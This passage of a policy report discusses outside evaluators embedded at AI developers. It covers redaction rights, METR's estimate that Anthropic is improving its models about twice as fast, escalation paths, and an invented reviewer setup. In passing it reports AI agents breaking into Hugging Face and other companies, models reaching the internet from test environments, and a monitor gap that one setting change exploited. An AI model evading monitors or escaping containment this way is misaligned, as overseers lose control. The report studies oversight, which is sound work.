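The restriction on Transluce could matter even more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings, but it could not publish that finding.

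### From a veto to a redaction right

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire October 20 review of the company's case on misalignment, but it let METR publish without redactions. When METR published two more reports on November 5, Anthropic could remove non-public information but could not block METR's conclusions.

Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the company has blocked others. If evaluators write ten reviews and the company blocks the two damning ones, the public sees eight favorable reviews and may conclude that the company has a perfect record. If the company can redact reviews but not block them, the public sees all ten verdicts, although some come with little evidence.

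The October review nevertheless included everything METR had written, while the November assessment left out most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. At least part of the difference comes from their subjects. The October review covered misalignment and safeguards, while the November assessment covered how fast Anthropic builds better models, which its competitors would want to know. Even when a contract protects an evaluator's conclusion, readers may be unable to check it.

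### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the fullest test so far of what an evaluator can learn inside a developer and then publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

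*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what Anthropic shared, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

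METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The evaluators compared how fast the score has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew from March 2024 to October 2025:

acceleration = recent growth rate ÷ earlier growth rate

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the method produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

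From this measurement and the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Well-specified tasks have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

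METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Some of these findings required inside access. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that one model produced a jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Scores for recent internal models contradict that reading and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that their expectations didn't drive the result.

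Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word on the question that matters most for next year's pace.

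METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Redaction hurts readers more when evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have interpreted it differently. Much of the public probably saw only the headline figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the news that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

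### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public about this subject in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. In May, METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on automated research but found the company's evidence inadequate.

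Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been defensible, but it omitted how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

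A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the definition is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

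The answer depends partly on how to read the second condition. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is too little if AI must produce the whole doubling, but enough if AI only has to be the plausible main cause, which is closer to Cotra's summary. The answer also depends on the starting point, because the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much may differ from METR's average for March 2024 to October 2025.

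Cotra could make this argument because METR had published its estimates and methods. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has been met, so neither her view nor METR's changes the company's obligations.

### How much of the evidence should be public

In September, before these redactions, Cotra argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She objects to the common idea that evaluators should mainly verify companies' safety claims, because she thinks those claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She argues that evaluators should instead produce evidence by forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the data as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made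 every difficult judgment correctly.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who share the danger but gain less from speed, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her example is METR's and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators did not publish their prompts or code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

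Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. METR's November assessment illustrates the problem. Access improved the METR team's own judgment, but everyone else has to rely largely on METR's reputation, and outside review was meant to reduce that kind of reliance.

Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Rivals could copy what they read, and attackers could exploit a description of a weak monitor. Charnock and colleagues also mention the fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Only the last reason conflicts directly with the purpose of the review, but a company can cite one of the others instead.

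Anthropic's stated reason for these redactions is also a safety argument. If its methods really doubled its pace, publishing them could speed up other developers, which someone worried about the risks of fast progress might not want. The redactions also protect its commercial lead, so outsiders can't infer its motives from them. The safety argument applies much less to evidence about safeguards, because rivals who copied a better monitor would make everyone safer. Cotra's case is therefore strongest for evidence about misbehavior, monitoring and incidents, and weakest for details of how a company trains better models.

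Companies could also share more of the sensitive evidence without publishing it immediately. Training details lose commercial value as newer methods replace them, so Anthropic could promise to publish the redacted parts after a year. It could also let a second evaluation organization read the full assessment and state publicly whether it agreed with METR. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow redaction right and a statement of whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. METR's arrangement includes such a statement, but Anthropic's redaction right is not narrow.

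### Who can stop what

Publishing a finding doesn't fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and report on its progress. In the example of the faulty monitor, this person could probably get the monitor repaired quickly, restrict the agents' permissions or argue for pausing the run. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning shows that management will sometimes agree to pause. But the senior employee works for the chief executive, who can overrule a request to stop.

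Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. As described then, that power would not directly cover a model in training or one that only staff use. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to select a majority of the company's directors. The Trust could change who oversees the chief executive, but that is a slow way to deal with a dangerous training run.

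Directors also depend on management for much of what they know. The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's findings without redactions, so OpenAI's managers can't decide which findings the committee sees. That also makes it harder for the committee to claim later that it wasn't warned.

Charnock and colleagues recommend taking particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when the company's own oversight has failed to address them. Officials may be able to stop a company against its will. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but those models were already available to customers. The United States has no standing agency that licenses training runs as the NRC licenses reactors. California's Office of Emergency Services collects developers' summaries of risks from internal use of their models, but halting models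 is not part of its role.

Congress can demand evidence even if it can't order a quick pause. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read METR's unredacted assessment. Legislators would need to know that there is something to ask for, and METR's public statement about the redactions helps with that.

Transluce, an evaluator, can take disputes as far as the committee, but its published terms don't provide for going to a government body. OpenAI's employees have that option, at least on paper. The company's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognizes their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. OpenAI has also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The agencies the policy names deal mainly with labor, discrimination,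 securities and other legal violations, so an employee who is worried about a model but sees no clear violation may find nobody equipped to judge it.

### What an outside reporting line changes

An embedded evaluator can't halt a training run, and the company can end the evaluator's access. But because the evaluator reports to an outside organization, management can't suppress a finding by overruling the person who made it. If an internal reviewer finds a problem with a monitor and their manager dismisses it, the reviewer has to accept that or risk their job by going further. An embedded evaluator can take the same evidence to an employer that has no product to launch and can publish at least the conclusion. The company can remove the logs from the published report, but it has to publicly explain the omission.

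A published report puts pressure on the company only if someone else cares about its findings. Customers could leave, investors could question the company's filings, and legislators could use the report to write a law. An evaluator at a nuclear plant doesn't need their help, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose fines and order a shutdown. An AI company that is ahead of its rivals and confident of keeping its customers might decide that a bad report would do it less harm than a month's delay.

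The company could also let a critical evaluator's agreement expire and say the pilot was complete. Evaluators could make this harder by getting both sides to promise to publish their reasons whenever an agreement ends early or lapses.

Public pressure is also slow. Under a quarterly schedule, a problem found just after one report might go unreported for 13 weeks, and the company would then need time to review the draft. An evaluator who objected to OpenAI's restart in July would have had about a day to reach someone with the authority to prevent it.

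Developers could agree in advance to pause briefly when an evaluator raises an urgent concern. For example, the senior safety employee might have to reply in writing within two days, with a copy to the board's safety committee, before the company expanded or restarted the run. The evaluator would not have a veto, but the company would have to consider the objection before going ahead, and the evaluator could later report that it had gone ahead despite the objection.

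## Dividing the work between inside and outside reviewers

A developer's own safety team, evaluators who work in its offices, their colleagues elsewhere and a public body with legal powers can all review the same model. Each does part of the work better than the others could.

### Who should do what

The internal safety team should run the continuous checks and make the repairs, because its members are there every day and can change the training run. When METR's evaluator found a bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators who could make such repairs themselves would end up judging their own work. The internal team's dependence on management also does less harm here, because engineers looking for faults to fix don't have to convince the public of anything.

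Embedded evaluators should verify the company's claims about those checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two ways to do this. In a confirmatory assessment, reviewers examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results. In a robustness assessment, they use independent methods.

Outside evaluators working inside a company can find gaps that other reviews would miss. At Anthropic, METR's evaluator discovered that the monitors covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic, so the monitors no longer covered it. A reviewer who only checked the monitors' catch rate on labeled traffic would have missed this gap, and a reviewer testing the model through an API could not have seen it.

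When evaluators work inside the developer, colleagues who stay outside should re-examine the evaluators' conclusions. These colleagues don't share an office with the developer's engineers, and they may know how other companies handle the same problem. They need access to the underlying evidence, and if they change the evaluators' wording, the original should stay on file next to the change.

The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* points out that people with no special access, such as users, journalists, lawyers and doctors, can also report flaws in released products that a small expert team would not think to look for. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter likewise want embedded evaluation to add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

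Enforcement should go to a public body, because a company can end an evaluator's contract but can't opt out of the law. If evaluators could block a release themselves, employees would also be more guarded with them and executives more eager to influence them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that in the most serious cases evaluators send the government a largely unredacted report written for that purpose. Brundage and colleagues want a public body to act as an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a lax reviewer's accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees financial auditors.

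A public body would usually know less about the models than either internal team, and it may have political reasons to be lenient or harsh. It should therefore act on the evaluators' evidence instead of repeating their tests, but it needs enough experts to question their findings. In the United States, no public body yet has this role for training runs or internal use.

### Why several reviewers can miss the same fault

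Suppose three reviewers look for the same faults, and each catches 60% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Now suppose all three rely on data from the company, and for one fault in five the data omit the evidence. Nobody can catch those faults, however skilled. For the remaining four in five, the reviewers together miss 6.4% as before:

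0.2 + (0.8 × 0.064) ≈ 0.251

They now miss about 25% of faults, nearly four times as many.

A fourth reviewer would lower the share of faults missed only to 22%, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 20%. Better data would help more. If the company's data omitted the evidence for only one fault in ten, the original three reviewers would miss about 16%.

Replacing one of the three with someone who gathers evidence independently, perhaps by staging misbehavior on the live system, would help even more. The other two, who rely on company data, together miss 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.16), or about 33% of faults. If the new reviewer also catches 60% of faults, whether or not they appear in the company's data, the team misses 0.4 × 33%, or about 13%. A weaker reviewer who caught 40% would reduce the figure to about 20%. A mediocre reviewer with separate evidence can therefore add more to the team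 than a good one who relies on the same company data.

This can happen even if the company hides nothing. At OpenAI, resets and early endings removed about a tenth of the agents' activity from the transcripts. Reviewers can also share a training background, a theory of what misalignment looks like, or an AI model that reads transcripts for them.

Developers that seem to have separate testing arrangements can share a supplier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from another company's test environment or while interacting with one. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about software and AI, relays a news report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test that a firm called Irregular ran. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and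 Meta, though that doesn't establish that it was at fault each time.

Planting faults can show how much reviewers' errors overlap. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30 of 50 planted faults. If their errors are independent, about 8 faults should escape both. If 16 escape both, the second reviewer has caught only 4 of the 20 that the first missed, and the developer would do better to replace one reviewer with someone who works differently. Reviewers should also write down their conclusions before comparing notes, or the first to speak may sway the others.

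### An invented example

Larkfield is an invented developer that releases a new model every two months and hosts six seconded reviewers, who are evaluators on loan from their employers. Its numbers are also invented, to show what a complete set of choices might look like and the drawbacks of each choice.

| Choice | Larkfield's arrangement | Knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Two nonprofit evaluation organizations, with three reviewers each | Both teams have to learn the same systems | Neither team can drop a finding without the other being free to pursue it |
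| Source of pay | Fixed two-year grants from a common fund | Salaries below what developers pay, so some experts stay away | Larkfield can't reward or punish reviewers through fees |
| Length of stay | 18 months, or nine releases | Long enough to learn what is normal | Friendships have time to form |
| Rotation | One reviewer leaves every three months, then waits a year before joining any developer | At least four of the six always have six months' experience | A newcomer regularly questions old habits |
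| Triggering events | Automatic notice from Larkfield's own change records | Many alerts turn out to be routine | Nobody at Larkfield decides what reviewers hear about |
| Publication | A short statement with each release and a full report every quarter | Employees may be more careful about what they say | Larkfield can't hold back an unfavorable conclusion |
| Unresolved concerns | Senior safety employee, then the board's safety committee, then a public body | Larkfield may share less if evidence can reach the government | Management can't have the last word |

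The fund doesn't exist yet and needs several contributors, so Larkfield's reviewers might have to start on foundation grants. Each organization also keeps two people outside Larkfield who may read everything its reviewers have read. They rework a random one in five of the conclusions, as engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Larkfield has to trust these four additional people with its secrets, so they read the most sensitive files in a secure room at Larkfield's offices.

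Apollo Research already removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company, and Larkfield's contract requires the same. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in both directions, so Larkfield's former employees must also wait a year before reviewing the company. This rule excludes recently departed engineers, who would know Larkfield's systems better than any other candidate. Larkfield could preserve some access to their knowledge by letting the reviewers interview former employees without hiring them.

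The reviewers receive an automatic notice when any of these things happens:

- A checkpoint beats Larkfield's best released model on general benchmarks.
- Staff start using a new model, or many more of them get access to it.
- Agents receive new tools, new permissions or much more computing power per task.
- Someone changes a monitor, or a monitor stops running.
- Engineers alter a training run because of alarming behavior.
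- An unexplained outage or security alert involves agents.

The last item would have covered the outage at OpenAI on July 4. With a release every two months, the notices would come in faster than six reviewers could investigate them. The six have about 50 working weeks between them in each cycle, before holidays. The contract therefore lets them choose which notices to follow up. It also reserves a quarter of their time for questions that no notice has raised, because a list of triggers covers only the dangers that someone foresaw.

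Quarterly reports alone would be too slow for a company that releases a model every two months. So on each release day the reviewers also publish a page stating which checkpoint they examined, what they couldn't see and whether any serious concern is still open. The page leaves out what individual employees said, so employees have less reason to keep quiet.

Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to let reviewers in. Larkfield's contract has no such clause, so its lawyers would probably want tighter limits on what reviewers see.

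An urgent concern goes first to Larkfield's senior safety employee, who has two days to answer in writing. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the board's safety committee has a week to respond. After that, the reviewers may write to the public body if the concern meets the contract's threshold, such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent danger. This takes nine days of a two-month cycle. If the danger is imminent, the reviewers contact all three at once.

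One of the reviewers' outside colleagues has to read a concern before it is shared outside the developer, which guards against exaggeration, but that colleague can't veto it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators who report serious risks to be protected from retaliation by their own organization as well as by the developer. Larkfield's reviewers have this protection in their contracts.

### How a combined design can fail

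In a badly run version of this arrangement, every group assumes that another has done the checking. Larkfield's engineers stop testing a monitor because they expect the evaluators to do it, the evaluators cite the engineers' last test, and officials cite the evaluators. An early sign is that the groups cite one another and nobody can name the person who last saw the monitor catch something. Staged faults can also reveal the problem. If the internal team catches fewer of them after the evaluators arrive, it has probably begun to rely on the evaluators.

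Evaluators can also gradually become the company's contractors, even with good intentions, because they are skilled people working beside engineers who need help. They debug a training environment or build a better monitor, and then have to judge their own work. Larkfield's reviewers could publish the share of their time they spent on questions they chose themselves. If that share falls from a half to a tenth, the company is directing the review, even if it doesn't pay them.

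A developer can use outside review mainly for publicity. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing a review could give people a false sense of security, because they may take the company's participation as proof that its practices are sound. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Warning signs include a contract that grants less access than the company promised, as Mowshowitz thinks happened with OpenAI, and an announcement that names the evaluator long before the evaluator publishes anything. A more direct test is to ask which of the company's decisions changed because of a finding. One quarter without an example proves little, because the company may have been right, but after two years without one, the company either doesn't need reviewers or isn't listening to them.

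The evaluators' own security may be weak. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in the AI-written software switched off the login check without warning. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. An attacker asked an agent for its key to the models and got it, then used about $600,000 worth of model access over the next three weeks.

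METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations often involve heavy model use. The developer had also given METR free access, so METR had no bill or spending limit to alert it. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. While attackers were probing METR's public systems, a bug in its website for viewing transcripts made unpublished data reachable, including some output from sensitive models that METR had put in the site's database by mistake. METR had taken the site offline after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. It has since hired a security lead and separated its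 public systems from its internal ones.

An evaluation organization that works with several developers is an attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of them. Developers will also share less with evaluators they consider careless, so poor security limits what evaluators can learn. Larkfield's reviewers use company laptops and leave their notes in the building, but their organizations' other systems still need protection. RUSI (2026), by a British defense think tank, matches types of access with the security risks they create, and evaluators could use it to decide what to protect first. METR's openness is a good sign, because an evaluator that never reports a near miss may not be looking for them.

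### If one developer is far ahead

Larkfield's arrangement assumes that other developers are at about the same level. If one company were far ahead, the common fund would have one large contributor, which would in effect be paying its own reviewers. A year's wait before joining any developer would also be a weaker deterrent, because everyone who wanted to work on the strongest models would hope to join the same company.

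If a company had no comparable rival, evaluators would also lose their best source of separate evidence. METR could test its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration against other developers' models. Without a rival's models, evaluators could compare a company only with its own past, using the company's own records. Under the earlier calculation, they would again miss a quarter of the faults.

Evaluators would also achieve less by threatening to leave if there were only one leading company. If there were several, evaluators who left one could work at another, and customers might follow them. If they left the only one, they could no longer examine the most dangerous models, and customers would have no better alternative. The company would have less reason to invite them, and Amodei's argument that rivals could verify one another's restraint would no longer apply.

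A large lead could make honest reviewing easier in one respect, because a month's delay matters less when no competitor is about to catch up. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a single project, controlled by the US government, to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Such a project could set one threshold for pausing without fearing that a less careful competitor would overtake it, though this advantage would shrink if another country were close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, without arguing for or against it.

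The proposal makes up for some of the missing outside pressure by giving groups inside the project different duties. One team would manage risks while a separate team estimated the probability of catastrophe at each stage. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve four steps by a supermajority: starting pretraining, starting post-training, using the model internally, and giving it more permissions. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, which limits the damage a saboteur could do.

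Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their objection to a panel modeled on the NRC's. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine it, and a representative could present it to keep the employee anonymous. An embedded evaluator could be a good representative, because the evaluator already understands the systems and doesn't depend on the project for promotion.

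These safeguards are weaker if everyone involved wants the project to win. Officials who believed the country's security depended on it would have a stronger motive to be lenient than the state examiners who protected local banks. Staged faults and separate teams would still help, but someone outside the project would have to choose and pay the teams. In a government project, that could be Congress. A private company with the same lead would have no such outside body unless legislators created one, so they would need to give evaluators a legal right of entry before the company was in a position to refuse them.
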